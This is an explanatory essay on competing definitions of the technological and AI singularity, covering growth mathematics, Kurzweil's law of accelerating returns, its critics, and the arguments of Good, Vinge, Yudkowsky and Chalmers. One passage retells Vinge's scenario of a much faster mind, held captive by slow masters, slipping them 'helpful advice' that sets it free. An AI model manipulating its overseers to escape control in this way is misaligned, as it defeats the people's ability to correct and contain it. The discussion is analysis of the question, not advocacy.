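# The technological singularity and the AI singularity: competing definitions, and why the take-off is hard to date

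## What does the word "singularity" mean, and which growth curves have one?

In writing about the future, the singularity is a hypothetical time when change becomes so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. The word is used for two claims. One is that technological progress as a whole will compound until human life changes beyond recognition. The other is that an artificial intelligence (AI) will reach general human ability, or begin to build its own better successors, and then increasingly surpass the people who made it.

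The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at zero. Similarly, in the textbook formula for queues, the average wait grows without limit as the rate at which customers arrive approaches the rate at which a clerk can serve them, and it is infinite when the two rates are equal. Real waits stay finite because customers give up and offices close, neither of which is included in the formula. A curve plotted against time has a finite-time singularity if it passes every number, however large, before a particular date.

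### How the word reached technology

The mathematician John von Neumann usually gets the credit for applying the word to technology. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir that Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, wrote for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

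Ulam gives no date for his conversation with von Neumann, does not present the sentence as a quotation, and does not make clear which of them chose the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called the first draft hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity, but the passage does not show whether either man had this meaning in mind. Later retellings are more definite than the original. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, attributes Ulam's words to von Neumann and adds a second "alleged" definition, about progress becoming incomprehensibly rapid and complicated, which does not appear in Ulam's passage.

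In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" set off by machines that design better machines, though Danaylov points out that he never used the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to machine intelligence in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, using a comparison to the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines it as "a point where our models must be discarded", a definition that still circulates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, where it means a period of very rapid change rather than a point.

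Vinge had read Ulam's sentence and noticed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect. So by 1993 Vinge, who did the most to establish the narrow claim, had seen that it differed from the broad one.

### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Writers differ on how demanding this standard is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from Oxford University, Ord (2026) describes a common feeling that AGI requires roughly human performance on most of the capabilities researchers test. Ord also describes a dissenting view from the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new abilities. By that measure, a machine could score well on every test and still rate poorly if it needed enormous amounts of data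 and computing to get there.

*Superintelligence* would go beyond human-level AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", whatever it runs on. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats the two as separate stages. That seems right, since the definition of AGI doesn't determine how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, or whether anyone would.

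*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, over repeated rounds. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), its defining feature is that the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. A single program rewriting its own code can meet that condition, and so can a research operation made up of people, AI agents and a lot of computing equipment.

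Writers also differ over how much human labour the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. Ord applies it to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for the point when AI can repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance, and reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached it. People who agree on the facts about a laboratory can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening there.

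An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as years of progress compressed into months or less. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, since Ord's definition of it includes cases where AI only multiplies research speed by a fixed factor and cases where the gains fizzle out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement the mechanism, the intelligence explosion the process and the singularity the end state.

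*Take-off* is the shift from ordinary growth to much faster growth that sustains itself. The term applies to economies as well as AI, whether the shift takes weeks or decades.

### Growth with and without a singularity

Let A stand for whatever is growing: the speed of computers, say, or some score for the ability of an AI system. Write dA/dt for the rate at which A is rising at a given moment. One equation then covers the standard cases:

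dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

The constant k sets the general pace. The number ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the size of A feeds back into its own growth.

At ε = −1 the exponent is zero, so there is no feedback and A grows linearly, rising by the same amount every month. At ε = 0 the rate of increase is proportional to A, as in a population where every animal has the same chance of breeding. A then grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Between these values, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. At ε = −½, for instance, it eventually grows with the square of time.

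When ε is above zero, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. The doubling time is proportional to 1/A^ε, so each doubling takes 1/2^ε as long as the last, a fraction that is below 1 unless ε is zero, when the doubling time stays constant. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. This is hyperbolic growth, and its singularity is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

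In this example, curve one doubles every 6 months. Curve two also takes 6 months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before: 4.8 months, then 3.84, then about 3.1. Its infinitely many doublings take a total of 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. The smooth curve through these doublings is A = (1 − t/30)^(−3.11), with t in months and A starting at 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.32. For comparison, the table includes a straight line that also doubles in the first 6 months.

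| Month | Straight line | Curve one (exponential) | Curve two (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 24 | 5 | 16 | 148 |
| 27 | 5.5 | 23 | about 1,280 |
| 29 | 5.8 | 29 | about 38,800 |
| 30 | 6 | 32 | no value |

At month 3, the curve heading for infinity is slightly lower than the other, at 1.39 times its starting value against 1.41. After a year it is higher, at about 4.9 times against 4, but measurement noise could easily hide that gap. After two years it is at about 148 times against 16.

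The same arithmetic appears in one of the first models of runaway AI. As Ord retells it, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI would take over making computers faster, while running on those same computers. Each doubling of speed would then halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took 2 years, the second would take 1 year and the third 6 months, and the singularity would come at year 4. This corresponds to ε = 1 in the equation above.

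A curve in this family has a singularity only if ε is above zero. Economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge" because it requires ε to be exactly zero. But a value just above zero may make very little difference in practice. With ε at 0.01 and a first doubling of 6 months, each doubling takes about 99.3% as long as the one before, and the singularity arrives after about 72 years. For a long while, nobody could tell that curve from an ordinary exponential.

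Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months, the second 6/2 months, the third 6/3, and so on. These times shrink toward zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so the curve has a finite value on every date. Whether a curve has a singularity is also a poor guide to how fast it grows in the meantime. By month 24, this curve has doubled 30 times and stands at more than a billion times its starting value, while curve two, which has a singularity at month 30, has reached 148. Curve two overtakes it only in the last second or so before month 30.

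Growth is *super-exponential* if its doubling time keeps shrinking. Ord reserves *singular growth* for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, and hyperbolic growth is the standard example. Many models of AI progress assume the equation above, in which all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this depends on the form of the equation, since replacing A^(1+ε) with A·log(A) gives a double exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite. This form could plausibly arise if A counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, because researchers learn a little from one another.

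Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, found this version more plausible than the equations that end at infinity, so he did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord cites, he explained that he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity on schedule. The usual view is that the formula stops describing the world before then, because a limit it leaves out starts to slow growth. Exponential formulas fail for the same reason. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until food and space run short, and then the curve flattens into an S. If a model predicts an infinite value on some date, it must fail by that date, but the prediction doesn't show what will happen instead.

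A model that must eventually fail can still be useful. If curve two described a real process up to month 29 and then broke down, it would have captured a nearly 39,000-fold rise. An exponential that matched curve two over the first year would have missed almost all of that rise.

Sometimes the infinity is also harmless, because it comes only from the choice of measure. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable on some fixed kind of task, that average goes to infinity, while its percentage of correct answers just reaches 100.

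### Two claims under one word

Much talk of the singularity isn't based on a growth curve. In the summer of 2026, Axios quoted one of the AI industry's leading figures as saying, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." That is a judgement about the present, with no growth law and no date at which anything becomes infinite. The same article mentions that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential". It would be unwise to take either label literally, though if we did, they would contradict each other, because an exponential never has a singularity.

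From here on, *technological singularity* means the broad claim that progress across technology compounds until human affairs change beyond what earlier experience can predict. *AI singularity* means the narrower claim that AI sets off this change by reaching general human ability or improving its own successors. Neither definition requires any quantity to become infinite. People often treat the two as one, including in online encyclopedias, typically by defining the singularity as runaway technological growth and then explaining it through Good's intelligence explosion. But either kind of progress could happen without the other. Medicine, energy and manufacturing could all speed up for decades without any machine that designs its successor, and an AI laboratory could automate its own research while the rest of technology continued at its old pace.

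## What is the broad technological singularity, and what supports it?

The broad claim is that technologies speed up one another's development. Better computers help engineers design better chips and help biologists read genomes sooner, and what both groups learn goes into the next tools. AI is one contributor among several in this view. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expects the singularity to come from "manifold intertwined technological revolutions" and not from computing power alone. The idea is older than computers, and the first data used to support it concerned coal.

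### Henry Adams and the coal curve

The American historian Henry Adams wanted to measure how fast society was moving. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he used the world's coal output. He counted it as usable power, because engines in 1900 got three or four times as much work out of each ton as those of 1840. By his rough estimate, this power doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked that rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the sea on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

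Adams had no statistics for the years before about 1820, so he assumed a slower doubling, of perhaps 25 or 50 years, extended it back to 1400 and left others to correct it. He was bolder about the future, writing that at the pace since 1800, every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

If usable power had kept doubling every decade, it would have grown about a thousandfold between 1900 and 2000. By most estimates, the world's energy use rose ten- to twentyfold, and more efficient engines account for only part of the difference. Adams had allowed for such a slowdown, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

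In a 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams replaced steady doubling with a rule of squares. He divided history into phases, the length of each in years being the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last about 17 and a half years, to 1917, and the final phase about four, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

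No data could support this rule, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Taking the square root of 300 years gives about seventeen years, but taking it of the same period in months, 3,600, gives 60 months, or five years. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, nevertheless seem right to count Adams as a forerunner. He used one fast-growing quantity to represent progress as a whole and then extended its curve, as later versions do.

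### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil presented his law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and developed it in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near*. The law involves two feedback loops. In the first, people use the methods produced by one stage of development to create the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In the second, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases.

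Any one method of improving a technology eventually reaches its limit. Transistors, for instance, can shrink only until they are a few atoms wide. Kurzweil argues that a new method then takes over and growth continues, which he calls a paradigm shift. In 2001 he estimated that the pace of such shifts was doubling every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at 2 times that rate, the second at 4 times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years. But nobody can check this total because there is no agreed way to count a year of progress, so the evidence has to come from things people can measure.

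### The price of computation

Kurzweil's strongest evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, plotted by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, exponential growth makes a straight line, but these points curve upward. Kurzweil puts the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

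The machines span electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, covers only integrated circuits. The trend therefore continued through four changes of method, which supports the idea that new technologies take over from old ones, at least in computing.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, turns the two feedback loops into equations. Let W stand for knowledge of how to build computers and V for the computing power a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

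dW/dt = cW

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the resources people devote to computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially:

dW/dt = cNW, with N = e^(gt)

Here c and g are constants. W now grows as a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate also grows exponentially. The second exponential comes from the model's assumption about spending, so independent evidence for it has to come from data on the machines, not from the model.

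The appendix also fits a formula to the twentieth-century data. Calculations per second for $1,000 equal 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The table lists the formula's results for several years and the doubling time in each, with all values after 2000 extrapolated.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 (one every 28 hours) | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
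| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 10^58.4 | 4 months |

*Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, reports that $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power forecast for that year, based on Kurzweil's own data. That would be roughly 10^14 calculations per second, the level the formula gave for about 2017.

Six or seven years late is not bad for a forecast of this length, but the doubling time is a bigger problem for the law. Going from 10^9.4 in 2000 to 10^14 in 2023 takes about 15 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. Even if the 2023 figure were ten times too low, the average would be about 15 months, no shorter than the formula's value for 2000. The price of computation kept falling exponentially, but these numbers don't show the second exponential, which distinguishes Kurzweil's law from a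 plain exponential. The numbers are rough, and the starting value comes from the fitted curve rather than an actual machine, so a careful survey of prices could change this conclusion.

Kurzweil found similar curves for computer memory, communication speeds and the number of computers on the Internet. His most striking example is the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at existing speeds, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. These are mostly information technologies, though, where he said the law is easiest to measure. A claim about all of technology also needs evidence from fields such as transport, energy and construction, where a thousand dollars has not bought twice as much every year or two.

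### What Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks

Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, and kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Nothing in the table above goes to infinity in that year, although people often picture the singularity that way. His fitted curve has a doubling time of about eight months in 2045 and continues past that year without a break. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite", but that the change would look like a rupture to people with today's limited minds.

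As Ord notes, Kurzweil set aside equations that reach infinity in his 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. In the 2005 appendix, he says the data seem to fit a double exponential, and he uses an argument about networks to defend his preferred form, in which growth is proportional to W × log(W).

The argument is about how much a network with n users is worth. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for linking computers, proposed that the value rises with n². If so, doubling the size of the Internet would double its value to each user. Kurzweil thought this was too high and argued that the value to each user rises only with the logarithm of n, which makes the total value proportional to n × log(n). Of the two formulas, only Metcalfe's produces a mathematical singularity when applied to the growth of knowledge.

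So 2045 marks a level that Kurzweil chose. The appendix puts a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and all of humanity, at ten billion people, at 10^26. His book sets the singularity in the year when the machines built in that year alone would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains, or 10^35 calculations per second. Other levels give other dates. On the appendix's figures, one brain's worth of computing costs a cent in about 2037, and all of humanity's costs $1,000 in about 2049. (Kurzweil's other well-known date, 2029, is for human-level AI and belongs to the narrow claim.)

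Computing on that scale would presumably change the world even if the curve never became vertical. But Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on how much computing one thinks is enough, on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and on a trend that was already behind schedule in 2023. He also grants that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level machines, since they need the right software.

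### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's other main piece of evidence is a plot of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. It shows how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps of billions of years at one end and a few years at the other. He takes this as a sign that biology and technology are part of a single process of acceleration.

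A list of events can produce a straight line on a log-log chart even if nothing accelerated. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago and one year ago. The gaps between events are then 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on, always 90% of the earlier event's age. Plotted against those ages, the gaps form a perfectly straight line because the historian gave equal attention to the last ten years, the ninety before them, the nine hundred before that, and so on.

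People do tend to remember the past this way. "Language" is a single entry on such a list, although it may have taken an enormous number of separate inventions, while the telephone, the radio and the computer get an entry each. The logarithmic axes also make disagreement hard to see. If the gaps varied between 20% and 80% of each event's age, the largest would be four times the smallest in relative terms, but a factor of four covers only about 6% of an axis running from one year to ten billion.

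If each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present, as the line on Kurzweil's chart implies, the milestones will cluster around the present whenever the list is compiled. A list compiled the same way in 1500 would have shown history converging on 1500. The line also implies infinitely many milestones before a fixed date. That is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejected for knowledge, so his chart and his equations, taken literally, describe different laws.

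One defence is that the lists come from many people. The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis combined thirteen of them into a set of "canonical milestones", and Kurzweil has used the resulting chart. Combining lists protects against one author's quirks, but not against a bias that all thirteen share. The lists may not be fully independent either, since one was Modis's own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*.

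Modis reached the opposite conclusion from his milestones. He fitted an S-shaped curve to them and found that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that an exponential curve fitted to the list predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. Someone else might count the smartphone or deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The list is weak evidence for either an approaching singularity or a slowdown that began in 1990 if it can support both.

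### Do all growth curves level off?

Modis has a more general objection. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, on which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth still to come. If X is the quantity and M its ceiling, then:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Growth is fastest halfway up the curve and then slows. Total US oil production, one of Modis's examples, fitted an exponential about as well as a logistic curve until 1951, when the two curves began to separate.

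He then asks how much growth remains by the time people notice. When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above the curve, which he considers a visible difference. At that point the ceiling is about seven times the current level. In his examples, growth began to seriously affect society at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, so at most a 14-fold rise remained, which would be far too little for a singularity.

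Computing seems to break this rule. Few people would deny that computers had a serious effect on society in 1990. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 then bought about 10^7 calculations per second, and the figure for 2023 was about 10^14 even after the shortfall. That is a ten-million-fold rise, while Modis's rule allows a 14-fold rise. Modis also predicted a ceiling on Internet use too early. In 2012 he expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, with large increases only later, but well over half were online by 2022.

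Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that the next one starts before the last has flattened, so the series adds up to continuing exponential growth. He points out that this had happened at least four times in computing. US oil is a later example, because hydraulic fracturing lifted annual production above its 1970 peak. Modis answers that the series is itself part of a larger S-curve, which must also level off.

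Modis is probably right about that in the end, but the point is less decisive than he suggests. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a limit but doubts that technology will approach it this century. The two therefore disagree about how high the limit is, which is very hard to estimate from the early part of a logistic curve. Past successions of one technology by another also do not guarantee a further one. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and named three-dimensional chips as the obvious successor, with carbon nanotubes, optical computing and quantum computing among the candidates. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but mainstream processors are still silicon integrated circuits.

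US economic output may be the most telling of Modis's examples for the broad claim, because it covers much more than computers. Modis finds that a logistic curve fits its history about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential, on a standard measure of error. This comparison overstates his case somewhat, since a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential and so can always fit about as well or better. But neither curve has a rising growth rate, so on either one the economy grew at a steady or falling percentage rate during decades in which computing became many millions of times cheaper.

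### The rising cost of each doubling

One explanation for this is that ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing the growth of various industries, products and firms with the number of researchers working on them. Their best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In their other cases too, research effort rose substantially while output per researcher fell sharply.

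The curve on the chart is smooth because companies kept hiring. If progress on chips is proportional to the number of people working on them, a doubling that now takes two years would take about 36 with the industry's workforce of the early 1970s.

This is a serious problem for the first of Kurzweil's feedback loops. In his equations, better computers speed up the search for knowledge, but no term accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied, researchers' tools kept improving, yet each researcher produced less progress. Output per researcher might have fallen further without those tools, but they did not help enough to maintain the pace of progress by themselves.

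Kurzweil's second loop fits the evidence better. It says that a technology attracts more resources as it improves, which is what happened with chips. His law and the economists' findings can therefore both be true of the past, but they imply different futures. A single industry can increase its researchers 18-fold by drawing people from elsewhere, but the whole economy can't do this for long, because the number of researchers can't outgrow the population indefinitely. If nothing else changes, progress across all of technology should slow as growth in the number of researchers slows.

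Kurzweil concedes that unenhanced humans could not think fast enough to keep progress accelerating. He imagines instead a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster, and suggests that a year of their work would be like a millennium. These scientists would do most of their thinking in machines, so even the best-known version of the broad claim depends on something like the narrow one.

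## What makes the AI singularity a different claim?

Kurzweil needs intelligent machines to keep his curve rising, but he treats them as a product of a general acceleration. In the narrower claim, the machines start the acceleration. That claim could be true even if chip prices, coal output and every other trend had been flat for a century, provided that somebody then built a machine better than people at building such machines. Its defenders therefore rely less on historical data and more on an argument that I. J. Good set out in a few sentences in 1965.

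### Good's argument

The idea that machines would overtake people predates Good. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good was interested in what would happen once such a machine began doing engineering.

In an early version of his argument, Good (1962) reasoned that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby, at many times the cost. A slightly larger budget would then let them build a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

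Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dropped the lizard and began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
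4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 is almost impossible to deny, because a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity must, by definition, surpass them at designing machines. The substantial claims are in steps 1 and 4. Good thought step 1 would more probably than not happen in the twentieth century. He said step 4 would "unquestionably" follow, but gave little argument for it. A machine that can design a better one might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to do it. If each improvement were half the size of the last, machines would keep getting better without anything like an explosion.

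The definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that could design better AI but couldn't run a hospital or write a decent novel might start the same chain.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and thought he could explain part of its behaviour. He made no such claim about the machines it would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later based his definition of the singularity on that kind of ignorance.

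### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vinge argues from an analogy with animals. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could do the same at much higher speeds might leave people about as far behind as people have left animals, and people might predict its actions about as poorly as animals would predict human history. Vinge thought his fellow science-fiction writers were the first to notice this limit on prediction. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer to the present.

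The limit on prediction applies mainly to what Vinge calls "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better than a human's in quality as well as speed. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that merely runs faster. Its results might arrive much sooner, but they would be the kind people produce. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he clearly doubts it.

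Even the weak kind could lead to loss of control. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The prisoner would need only more time to think, not thoughts beyond human understanding.

He lists four routes to superhuman intelligence:

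- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, perhaps together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman intelligence.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The last two routes enhance people and don't need autonomous AI. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and thought it would very likely be easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He recommended research on human-computer chess teams, software that helps groups work together, and direct connections to the nervous system. He also thought the Internet might reach the singularity first.

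Strictly speaking, Vinge's singularity is wider than the AI singularity, because it requires only that something more intelligent than people exists. That standard is hard to pin down. If a test score were enough, it had already been met by 1993, when Vinge wrote that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the upheaval to follow soon after its arrival, and wrote of what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

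### Three schools of thought

By the 2000s, people were using Vinge's word "singularity" for both Good's idea and Kurzweil's. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the discussion into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

The broad claim is accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil. Its core is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, change follows smooth curves, and people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

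Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and the school's core claim is that a world with better minds will be different in kind. In its strong form, the claim is that such a world is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level.

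Yudkowsky counts himself in Good's school, which predicts an intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process runs into physical limits.

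The core claims support one another, but the strong ones are incompatible. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, in which research would start to run at the speed of transistors and progress would outpace Moore's law. The strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion also contradict each other, because a rapid climb to the limits of physics is a prediction about the world after superhuman AI.

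Absolute unpredictability looks the weakest of the three strong claims. A beginner who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, people who knew what a superhuman system was aiming for might predict that it would succeed without being able to predict how.

Yudkowsky also complained about definitions offered without an argument. One old FAQ defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. By that definition, Modis's S-curve of milestones would place the singularity around 1990, though few people noticed it.

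### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted an argument whose opponents would have to say exactly which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

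1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows much more time than most talk of an explosion does. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

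Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And if unguided evolution could produce human intelligence, human designers should be able to do so much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since conceiving children in a better way does not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same problem, because beyond some point copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. With machine learning, by contrast, a better learning algorithm or more training should give a better system, and this is the method that produced the AI of the 2020s.

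The third premise is Good's explosion, to which Chalmers adds an assumption that Good left out. This proportionality thesis says that a given increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the starting level, so the thesis only has to hold for a few dozen generations to produce an increase of that size.

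If the thesis fails, machines may improve in every generation without ever becoming much more intelligent than the first. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. An endless series of these gains compounds to only about 21%.

Critics often say that intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can measure and multiply. Chalmers thinks the argument works even if they're right, because it requires only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Programming ability could then explode, and other abilities would increase to the extent that they correlate with it. How closely they correlate is an open question, and he finds it easier to believe that the ability to do science would increase this way than the ability to be happy.

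David Chalmers sorts what might prevent a singularity into three groups. Structural obstacles mean that no ability keeps amplifying itself for long. Correlation obstacles mean that one ability does, but few others improve with it. Defeaters stop people or AI systems from creating more intelligent systems even though they have the ability. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely, because people may decide not to build such systems, or the systems may decline to build their successors.

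### Thorstad's case against it

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, concentrates on the third premise. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the idea that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require exponential or faster growth over a long period. He thinks this claim starts out improbable and needs very strong evidence.

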